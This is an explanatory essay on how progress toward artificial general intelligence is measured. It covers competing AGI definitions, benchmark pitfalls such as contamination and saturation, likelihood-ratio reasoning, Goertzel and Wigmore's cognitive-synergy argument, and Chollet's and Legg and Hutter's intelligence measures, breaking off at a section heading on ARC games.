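# Measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence, and whether intermediate results are reliable signals

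## What it means to measure progress toward general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a human. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The term caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. The usual example was Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considers it a put-down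 of everyone else's work, and points out that much of the "narrow" research on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

An intermediate result is any performance by a system short of AGI that someone offers as evidence of progress toward AGI. Researchers have disagreed since at least the time of Deep Blue about which of these results are reliable evidence.

### Why the finish line looks easier than the halfway mark

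Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, is a blog post on this difficulty by two colleagues who were working on an AGI system called OpenCog. They could name several fairly obvious tests for a finished system. One is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text chat. Another is for a robot to attend university and earn the same grades as other students, on the same terms. People argue about which test is best, but nobody needs a theory of intelligence to run one. Earning a degree, for example, takes so many abilities at once that the examiner can ignore how the machine works.

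If the robot fails its degree, an examiner can't tell from the mark alone whether it is 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way to AGI. The examiner would also have to know which abilities are missing, how hard each will be to add, and whether the finished design will keep the abilities the robot already has. Goertzel similarly concluded in a survey of the field for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* that measures of finished AGI may be relatively straightforward, while measures of partial progress remain controversial.

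AGI researchers disagree about whether passing smaller tests would show progress toward general AI. Goertzel and Wigmore list a few such tests: walking into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, answering questions about a story, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Some researchers think only a system already well on its way to AGI could pass any of these, while others think a program built for the specific test probably could. Goertzel and Wigmore concede that the only way to find out who is right is for many people to try very hard over a long time. In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace suggested a compound test made of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that someone must then decide how much each task counts, and that different weightings will rank different systems first.

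Since 2011, it has become harder to tell what would count as reaching AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as "70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), found that neither September statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and noted that no generally accepted test exists. A figure like 70 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what 100 percent is and what the units are.

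### How the choice of endpoint moves the halfway mark

Three definitions show the problem. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

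Hendrycks and colleagues split human cognition into ten domains, following a standard model from intelligence research. Measured against a well-educated adult, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 57% in total, up from 27% for GPT-4. Hendrycks' organisation, the Center for AI Safety, also helps to run the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects. Hills reports in *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks* that GPT-5 reached a professional standard on 1.7% of them.

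The two figures don't contradict each other. The 57% is a share of points on tests of separate abilities, many of them simple for people. The 1.7% is a share of whole paid jobs, and one missing ability can sink a job. Hendrycks and colleagues say outright that they measure human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI. (Freelance projects are also a thin slice of the economy, so 1.7% is only a rough stand-in for progress by the charter's definition.)

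A low score can also rise quickly. When the index came out, the best system automated 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Even within a single definition, whether a model is halfway to general AI depends on how its scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten domains out of ten points each and add the results. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Anyone who thinks a general intelligence is only as good as its weakest ability would take the lowest domain score instead of the sum. By that rule, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0%, which shows no progress from one to the other.

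ARC Prize's definition is based on how little experience a system needs to learn something new; existing knowledge doesn't count by itself. In ARC Prize's puzzle games, where the player has to work out the rules, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet first. Astra looks much less efficient if its training counts as experience along with its moves in the game.

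Forecasts also depend on the endpoint chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047, and full automation of labour by 2116. The two questions sound nearly alike, yet the same group of experts gave answers 69 years apart. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

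### The vocabulary of testing

A specialised system is designed or trained for one task or one kind of test, as Deep Blue was for chess. An integrated architecture combines interacting parts, such as memory, planning, learning and perception, and its designers expect general ability to come from the combination. OpenCog, for example, has multiple memory systems, each with its own learning process. How general a system is and how well it performs are separate matters. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

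A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's version, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*).

Most benchmarks test a model together with a harness, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect the score. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games in two harnesses, the best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

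The human baseline is the human performance that testers compare the system against. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public to play its games and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Because this excludes everyone who got stuck, the baseline is harder to beat than a median for everyone who tried would be. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them the system outperforms. "Human level" can therefore mean different things on different benchmarks.

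Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it does. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a crude failure in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. Subtler failures are more common. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at three benchmarks of paid digital work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect score gains to track real usefulness, but the tasks are so well-defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

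Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the old software flaws used in its hacking tests. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, the company built a new version of one test from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that scores rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, with human experts at around 90%.

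### What makes a result a reliable signal

Percentages answer a question about distance. Often there is an earlier question about direction: does this approach lead to AGI at all, or will it stall somewhere short? A result bears on that question only if it is more probable in one case than in the other. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and it tells an observer how far to move:

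odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result if the approach leads to AGI ÷ probability of the result if it does not)

Suppose a system passes a test, and the probability of a pass is 0.6 if the system's approach leads to AGI and 0.2 if it doesn't. A pass is three times as likely if the approach leads to AGI, so it triples the odds that it does. An observer who gave the approach a 25% chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 3, would now give it even odds, or 50%. Of 100 such approaches, 25 lead to AGI, and 15 of those pass the test. Of the 75 that don't, 15 also pass, so half of the 30 that pass lead to AGI.

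Now suppose the probability is 0.6 in both cases. Then 15 of the 25 pass, and so do 45 of the 75. Since 15 out of 60 is the same 25% the observer began with, the observer has learned nothing from the pass. Even an impressive feat that only one system in a thousand could manage is no evidence if dead ends manage it equally often.

The same rule applies to failures. In the original example, a failed test has probability 0.4 if the approach leads to AGI and 0.8 if it does not. That ratio of one half should lower the observer's estimate from 25% to about 14%. But a failure is uninformative whenever a pass would be, so a research group whose system scores badly can fairly ask whether a system on the right track would have done any better at that stage.

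The faults defined above make a pass weaker evidence. If the test questions have leaked into the training data, for example, passing becomes easier for all systems, especially those that would otherwise have failed. If the two probabilities rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.5, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.4, and the same pass raises the observer's probability from 25% to about 32% instead of 50%.

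Several results together can give stronger evidence than one. Two passes with a ratio of 3 each would combine to a ratio of 9 and bring the observer to 75% if they are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of approach it is, the first pass doesn't make the second more likely. Ten exams that all reward recall of textbook facts provide evidence closer to that of one result than of ten.

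All these probabilities are invented. Real ones are hard to estimate because there is no set of past approaches, some that led to AGI and some that didn't, from which to count frequencies. Still, using the ratio requires anyone who cites a result to say how likely it would have been if they were wrong, and most of the disagreement is about that probability.

### Five views and four questions

Goertzel and Wigmore suspect that no test of an incomplete general system will be very useful. Under their hypothesis of tricky cognitive synergy, a simple specialised system beats an incomplete general one on any given task, so a poor score doesn't show that the general system's developers have taken the wrong approach. ARC Prize, however, thinks a good test is possible if it uses tasks the system has never seen and must learn on the spot. Burnell et al. and Hendrycks et al. would rather measure a system's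 strengths and weaknesses across the whole range of human mental abilities.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and tracks it over time. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 the following June. Mitchell, a sceptic, argues that a machine that does well on an exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could. If she is right, rising scores may not lead to general AI.

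These views part on four questions:

1. Does general ability appear gradually as a system improves, or suddenly, once the last pieces are in place?
2. When a model, its harness and its tools score well together, which part earned the score?
3. Can a specialised system, or training aimed at the test, pass for general ability?
4. Do high scores carry over to other tasks and to real work?

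## The view that partly built systems cannot be judged by their results

Goertzel and Wigmore expect general ability to appear late and fairly suddenly, and specialised programs to win almost any test until then. If both expectations are right, they would explain why nobody has found a good test for a half-built AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore offer this as a conjecture, write that they have proved nothing, and leave open the simpler possibility that researchers just haven't been clever enough to find the right test.

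### Tests that someone can always see a way around

Each practical test they discuss requires several abilities. To make coffee in a stranger's house, for instance, a machine has to recognise the coffee maker, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cupboard. Besides the story and video-game tests, they list the elementary-school reading curriculum, which includes picture books and plain texts.

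Goertzel and Wigmore don't describe how a specialist would beat these tests, but it's easy to imagine. A robotics team could train its robot on thousands of kitchens and every common model of coffee maker, and the robot might still be unable to make toast. The books in a reading curriculum are a known list, so a story program could learn which answers usually go with which questions. Most video games have walls, enemies and points, so a programmer could build in routines for those.

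In the discussion under the post, Goertzel gave a real example. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, which is why IQ tests include analogies. Some programs of the time solved the same problems reasonably well but could do nothing else useful. The test was informative about people because their abilities are correlated, and a machine's abilities need not be correlated in the same way.

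Goertzel had already tried to write better tests. In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), he proposed enrolling AI systems in existing online courses. For systems that control a robot or a virtual body, he proposed a set of "AGI Preschool Tests" based on the idea that people have several distinct kinds of intelligence. By 2011, he and Wigmore were asking whether general intelligence itself was the source of the difficulty.

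### From trickiness to tricky cognitive synergy

In many complex systems, a small change in construction makes a large difference to behaviour. Goertzel and Wigmore call a high-level property of a system "tricky" if its existence depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. Their basic hypothesis is that general intelligence is tricky when computing resources are limited.

They think one of the main reasons is cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several parts that work well only in combination. In *Does the Future of AGI Lie in Cognitive Synergy?*, Goertzel compares the parts of a mind to the organs of a body, which evolution has adapted to one another. AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly developed learning, memory and reasoning programs in separate communities, on different principles and for different tasks. Goertzel suspects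 that the main thing missing from AI is a way to make such parts support each other closely.

The limit on resources matters because it makes the parts depend on each other. Goertzel's later paper *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes a mind with a different learning process for each kind of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and events. Each process on its own runs into a combinatorial explosion, meaning that the possibilities multiply too fast for any computer to search them all. For example, a planner cannot consider every sequence of actions, but it may do well if memories of similar situations narrow the search. With unlimited computing power, the planner could manage without this help.

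Goertzel and Wigmore illustrate the hypothesis with an imaginary design that has ten critical components. With all ten, the system reaches human-level AGI. With eight, it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. The list of ten is only an example, since they suspect that many routes lead to AGI and that some designs might need seven parts or have no separable parts. They claim only that an incomplete version of any such design would fall far short of the finished one.

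The argument so far explains why an unfinished system would score badly, but not why tests would fail to measure its progress. To explain that, Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger premise, tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any task, and any six of the ten components working without the other four, some much simpler system would do the task much better.

They give two reasons why this might be true. A component that has to work with many others may be harder to build than one that works alone, and it may have to be more complicated. Both reasons matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

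On this view, a simple specialised program will pass any given test more easily than a partly complete AGI will. Ranking systems by test score therefore puts the specialised programs first, including those that don't lead toward AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore add that two thirds of an AGI system may be no more useful than two thirds of a human brain, and that developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling intermediate results.

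The argument is limited in two ways. Goertzel and Wigmore state the premise for a system with six of its ten components, so a system with nine might already beat the specialized programs, and tests could then track the final stage of development. The premise also says that for each task, some simple program does better than the partly built system. A programmer has to know the task to write that program, so the premise is much weaker when the tasks are secret.

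### A worked illustration

A simple model makes the argument easier to check. It is an invented illustration and doesn't come from Goertzel and Wigmore. Suppose each of ten components has a quality between 0 and 1, and the performance of the whole system is the product of the ten:

performance = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

If all ten components are equally good, performance is the quality of one component raised to the tenth power.

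| Quality of each component | Performance of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Raising every component from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the overall score only from about 0% to 11%. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 takes half as much improvement in the components and adds another 49 points. If the components improve at a constant rate, the score climbs about nine times as fast in the later period. Someone who watched only the score would think the project had been stuck for years and then had a breakthrough, when measuring the components would have shown steady progress.

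A specialised program that scores 0.30 on the same task would beat the general system until the general system's components reached a quality of about 0.89, even though the specialised program has no prospect of becoming an AGI.

The score also doesn't show what is wrong. Ten components at 0.76 give a performance of about 0.06, and so do nine components at 0.95 with one at 0.1. The first system needs work on every component, but the second needs only one repaired. In the discussion under Goertzel and Wigmore's post, Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, described the same problem with patients. Psychologists can reliably measure that someone has become bad at planning after a brain injury, but planning depends on many processes, so it is very hard to tell which of them the injury has damaged. Goertzel replied that AGI developers have an advantage because they can look inside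 the system, change something slightly and see what happens.

The model also shows a weakness in the argument. A performance of 0.11 is about a hundred times better than 0.001, and a sensitive enough test would detect the difference. Testers can therefore see progress even when scores are low, provided that they compare a system with its own earlier versions. Progress is harder to judge when they compare the system with specialised programs, or when they don't know whether its design can be completed.

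Measuring components also depends on a theory of which components matter, and a researcher who rejects the theory will reject the measurements. If the synergy hypothesis is right, some components may also perform poorly when tested alone and well only when the others are present.

### Loosemore's uneven map

Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher who had argued that the field faces a "complex systems problem", put forward a more pessimistic version in the same discussion. His version starts with two spaces, one whose points are possible sets of mechanisms for a mind and another whose points are ways of behaving. Each set of mechanisms produces some behaviour, so the first space maps to the second.

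Developers would like this mapping to be smooth, so that a slight change to the mechanisms of a poorly working system makes it work slightly better. Loosemore thinks the mapping for intelligent systems is often badly uneven, and the design that behaves slightly better may be very different from the current one. The team can then spend months tuning the current design's parameters without making progress or knowing why.

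Goertzel agreed that trickiness exists inside components as well as between them, but thought careful analysis could still produce a workable design. Loosemore expected dead ends to be common. He proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, using many findings from cognitive psychology, because evolution had presumably found a region around that design where the mapping is relatively smooth.

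Goertzel and Wigmore warn only that a nearly finished system may score poorly. If Loosemore is right, a system may also score well when it is nowhere near finished, because it can behave almost correctly and still need a complete redesign to improve further. Loosemore offered theoretical reasons for his view but no measurements of how often this happens.

### Attempts to rescue testing

Several people in the discussion thought a good test was possible. Wallace's proposal to combine many tasks has remained popular. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says there will probably never be a single test, because of the "general" in AGI. Goertzel worried about how to weight the tasks, but his more basic objection was that a developer could bundle together a specialised program for each task. The bundle would get a higher average score than a true AGI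 project until that project was fairly advanced.

Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tests, as Shane Legg had reported doing, which would make it harder to prepare a program for each test. Goertzel answered that the generator must still draw its tests from some distribution, and that choosing the distribution is another way of weighting the tasks. His objection is right about rankings between systems with different strengths, but it matters less when one system does better than another across nearly every reasonable distribution.

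Josh Jordan proposed the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs for compressing text. To compress a text well, a program must predict what comes next, and it predicts better the more it knows about language and the world. Goertzel accepted that a human-like mind connected to a compressor would probably do very well. But he thought researchers could make small gains by adjusting the statistics of existing compressors, which would teach them little about AGI. He suspected there might be no feasible progress for the prize to reward between those small gains and a human-like mind.

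That doubt looks weaker today. Developers train large language models to predict text, which is mathematically the same problem as compressing it. The models have improved through many intermediate stages, though people can still dispute whether those stages lead to AGI. Compression is also still used as a basis for tests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites SuperARC, a test for superintelligence based on compressed modelling and recursive prediction.

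Loosemore suggested examining how a system acquired its abilities, so the developers of a robot that makes coffee would have to show the history of learning behind that skill. Goertzel replied that developers could cheat by programming in the finished skill and having the system reveal it in stages, as if it were growing up. This trick works only on testers who can't inspect the system or choose what it learns next. But Goertzel wanted a test that requires no knowledge of a system's internals, and his objection holds for that kind of test.

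Goertzel made two concessions that limit the original argument a good deal. In one, he told an anonymous commenter that people working within a particular approach can measure their progress perfectly well, though the measurements make sense only to the extent that one has confidence in the approach. For example, an OpenCog developer could learn something by checking whether the memory systems were starting to help each other, but the result might not impress someone sceptical of OpenCog. Goertzel still thought it was hard to measure progress purely by what the system accomplishes.

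Goertzel still thought one kind of test had promise. Examiners would assemble many qualitatively different tasks, keep them secret from the competitors, and watch the systems learn. Since nobody could write specialised programs in advance, he thought the test might be hard to pass with either one such program or a collection of them. He warned that it would be complicated to run. The anonymous commenter doubted that any problem is completely new, since a sufficiently abstract description will always put it in a familiar category. If so, a developer could prepare for the categories without knowing the tasks.

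The recent "Turing-AGI Test", proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, comes close to this design. Judges set tasks that they do not reveal beforehand. According to the paper, it would be welcome if every system failed, because that would deflate hype about AGI. That result would be much less useful for Goertzel and Wigmore's purposes, because it would show that AGI had not arrived but not which system was closest.

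### Does the argument excuse a failing project?

Goertzel and Wigmore were building an AGI system that had not produced spectacular results, and they argued that a lack of such results means little. They recognised that this argument could look self-serving, and said they would love someone to find a rigorous test, if only to persuade sceptics and funders. Goertzel kept looking for one. *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) proposed a measure called the APIQ, which depends on how well a system answers a standard set of queries covering the main aspects of human-like intelligence.

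Their motives don't settle whether the excuse is a good one, but it helps to compare how likely a bad score is under a sound design and under an unsound one. Suppose an unfinished system scores badly with probability 0.95 if its design is sound and 0.98 if it is not. A bad score then lowers an observer's confidence in the design from 25% to only about 24%. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right about how unfinished systems behave, critics shouldn't make much of a poor result.

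A partly built system's poor scores also give no reason to believe that its design will work. Developers of a hopeless project can offer the same excuse, and an observer who looks only at scores can't tell the two projects apart. Confidence in the design has to come from elsewhere, such as the theory behind it or measurements of its components. A funder who doubts the theory has no reason to pay for the project just because its bad results are uninformative.

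The argument is a reason to discount one bad score, but not an indefinite series of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sound project has a 10% chance each year of completing enough of its design to take off, while an unsound one has no chance. The probability that a sound project is still waiting after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten years without a take-off should then lower the observer's confidence that the project is sound from 25% to about 10%, and twenty years should lower it to about 4%.

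To apply this, someone has to say how long a sound project should take. In the late 2000s Goertzel gave talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that humanity "certainly didn't" try at the time. That may well be true, as funding was tiny by today's standards. But a forecast that depends on effort is hard to refute, because a lack of effort can always explain the delay.

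Goertzel also predicted how AGI programs would perform on the secret, varied tests he thought might work. Most would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of internal completeness, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment". Their abilities would then make a large jump, followed by steady progress. The prediction would be wrong if integrated systems improved gradually on such tests as their developers added components.

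The weak point is that he did not define the critical level, so any system that scores badly could be just below it. The prediction would be a strict test only if developers declared in advance which components they still lack and when they expect the jump. A jump alone would not confirm synergy, since a change in the test conditions or in the training could also cause one. For example, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% on unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models at 97% or higher by November 2026. These scores alone don't show whether synergy contributed to the increase.

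### Goertzel's view in 2026

Goertzel has applied the argument to other people's successes as well as his own project's difficulties. In January 2023 he judged that ChatGPT was "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress toward human-level AGI. In October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a big step but not exactly toward AGI. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he said human-level AGI was possible but not probable in 2026, and he thought further scaling of language models was unlikely to produce it.

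Goertzel's fullest recent restatement of this view is *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (May 2026). He writes that a human-level architecture is fundamentally trickier to build than even a very smart chatbot, and that the "big intelligence payoff comes only when all the parts are effectively working together". Developers who chase short-term rewards will therefore find it hard to stay with such a design. His current design, Hyperon, combines a shared store of knowledge with logical reasoning, a system for allocating attention, and evolutionary learning. He thought human-level AGI could arrive within 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48.

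The post also appeals for staff and investors, and later results have weakened some of its evidence. Goertzel claimed that using ten times as much training compute was improving benchmark results only about twofold, and that these gains were not the kinds of generalisation AGI researchers care about. Within months, leading models' scores had risen from almost zero to nearly full marks on games that ARC Prize designed to test learning in unfamiliar situations. Goertzel could still reply that the games don't test abilities he considers essential, such as memory that lasts from one session to the next.

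Language models raise another problem for the 2011 argument. On its ten-component picture, a system missing several major components should hardly function. In the interview with Shapira, Goertzel says language models lack some common sense, self-understanding, creativity and grounding in reality, and are poor at several kinds of memory, so by his own list they are missing several major components. Yet he also says they write essays, do mathematics, work out new physics theories and control robots.

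Goertzel can avoid the contradiction by saying that language models are not incomplete AGIs but a different kind of system, one that can serve as an "amazing knowledge oracle" for a real AGI. The 2011 argument then never applied to them. But it would cover only designs like his own, and couldn't explain why progress toward AGI should be hard to measure in general. Alternatively, he can accept that language models are partial AGIs, in which case missing components do less harm than he and Wigmore supposed. He does say that nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI has gained its abilities.

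Goertzel does trust one measure of progress, the growth of computing power. In the same interview, he says he still thinks 2029 is a good estimate for human-level AGI, and he credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who arrived at that date in 2005 by plotting this growth. Kurzweil compared the capacity of computers with that of the brain and assumed that the software would catch up. His forecast doesn't depend on testing partly built systems, because it tracks an input to AI research rather than what the systems can do.

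## The view that learning new tasks is the right test

Goertzel thought a good test might consist of secret, varied tasks that a system would have to learn on the spot. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, arrived at a similar test by asking what intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill when they should have been measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He proposed a formal definition of intelligence based on this efficiency and a set of puzzles to go with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of those puzzles.

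### Why skill at a task can be bought

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have served for learning many other things, so strong chess is good evidence that a person is generally capable. This inference fails for a machine, because its developers can write in what they know about chess or have it practise on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" any level of skill, as Chollet puts it, and the score is then little evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

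He gives an example from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The winning models are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can use them on the real-world version of the same problem.

AI researchers have often complained that critics move the goalposts, and Chollet uses the same argument to respond. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer did something impressive, such as playing good checkers, critics said that this wasn't thinking. Chollet thinks researchers who complain about this confuse a process with its product, because writing a checkers program takes intelligence but the finished program need not have any. In his view, a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

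He does not object to skill tests when the skill is all that anyone wants. A hospital buying software to read X-rays should test how well it reads X-rays. He objects when someone cites the result as progress toward general AI. If enough money and data will get any approach through a test, a dead end is about as likely to pass as an approach that leads to AGI, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

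### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over some range of tasks, taking account of three things. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts. Experience is the new and relevant information it picks up while learning, so a repeated example counts only once. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system must work out because its training doesn't supply it. Someone who learned to drive in one town needs little generalisation to drive in the next, and more in a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

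Suppose two programs reach full skill at the same game (the numbers are invented). The first has 10% of the solution built in, learns 30% from practice and has to extrapolate the remaining 60%, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second also starts with 10%, but it gets 80% from training and extrapolates only 10%, so it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. An ordinary benchmark would rank them equal, but Chollet's measure scores the first more than thirteen times higher.

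Chollet takes these quantities from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. There is no general method for finding that program, so nobody can calculate the quantities for a real system, but the definition still works as a guide to designing tests.

Skill-acquisition efficiency is also open to doubt as a definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 paper in the form of a dialogue, doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to such efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it. That weaker claim may be enough for measuring progress. If a general intelligence must be able to learn efficiently, then a system that can't isn't one, whatever else intelligence involves.

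### An older measure that covers every possible task

Twelve years earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had looked for a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and robots. An IQ score wouldn't do, because it only places a person relative to other people. They collected informal definitions from experts and distilled them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

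Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
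- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Doing well in one 10-bit environment therefore adds as much to the score as doing equally well in 1,024 20-bit environments.

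Legg and Hutter justify this preference for simplicity with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Some human intelligence tests rely on the same principle. In Raven's matrices, for example, the test-taker has to continue a sequence of shapes, and the correct answer follows the simplest pattern that explains the sequence.

The measure can't be computed, for the same reason that Chollet's can't. Showing that a program is the shortest one for the job requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will ever finish running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value as computing time grows without limit. They warn that building a practical test from it isn't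 straightforward.

The result also depends on the programming language used to write the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess environment would be very short and would have a large weight. If the same environment took 20 more bits in another language, its weight would fall by a factor of about a million, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. Goertzel's question about who decides how much each task counts therefore applies even to a test that includes every possible task.

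*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. Under that weighting, a practical task like running a hospital would count for almost nothing because it takes a very long program to describe.

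By Chollet's standard, the formula is also incomplete because it gives credit for reward without subtracting anything for built-in knowledge. Most of the weight lies on a limited number of simple environments, so a developer could in principle get a large share of the score by preparing an agent for those. Chollet's definition avoids this by dividing by priors, but it still has a weighting problem because someone has to choose the range of tasks. He chooses tasks suited to people and gives up on comparing people with flies.

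### From the definition to the puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The design controls the three quantities in Chollet's definition without calculating them. The test-taker gets only a few examples, which limits experience. Every puzzle has a different rule, which keeps generalisation difficulty high, and official scoring uses hidden puzzles so that developers can't prepare for particular ones.

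To compare people and machines on the basis of the same prior knowledge, the puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist, simple counting, and the difference between inside and outside. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), children typically acquire these concepts before age four. The puzzles contain no language because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a task in English would disadvantage any AI without extensive training on text and anyone who doesn't read English.

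The best evidence that the puzzles measured something different came in 2024. Language models had improved on most benchmarks for five years as developers gave them more data and computing power, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose only when OpenAI introduced a new method with its reasoning models, first o1 and then o3. ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark at the time to identify this change precisely. ARC Prize is judging its own product, but the pattern of scores at least shows that the test did not duplicate the others. The signal didn't last, and ARC Prize believes this is because later models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles.

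ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder to find. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize also wanted better data on human performance. The usual evidence for the first version was two people's scores of 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that nothing else is known about these two people, and that crowd-workers in an independent study averaged 64% on a public set. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 untrained people and kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts.

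### Games with no stated rules or goal

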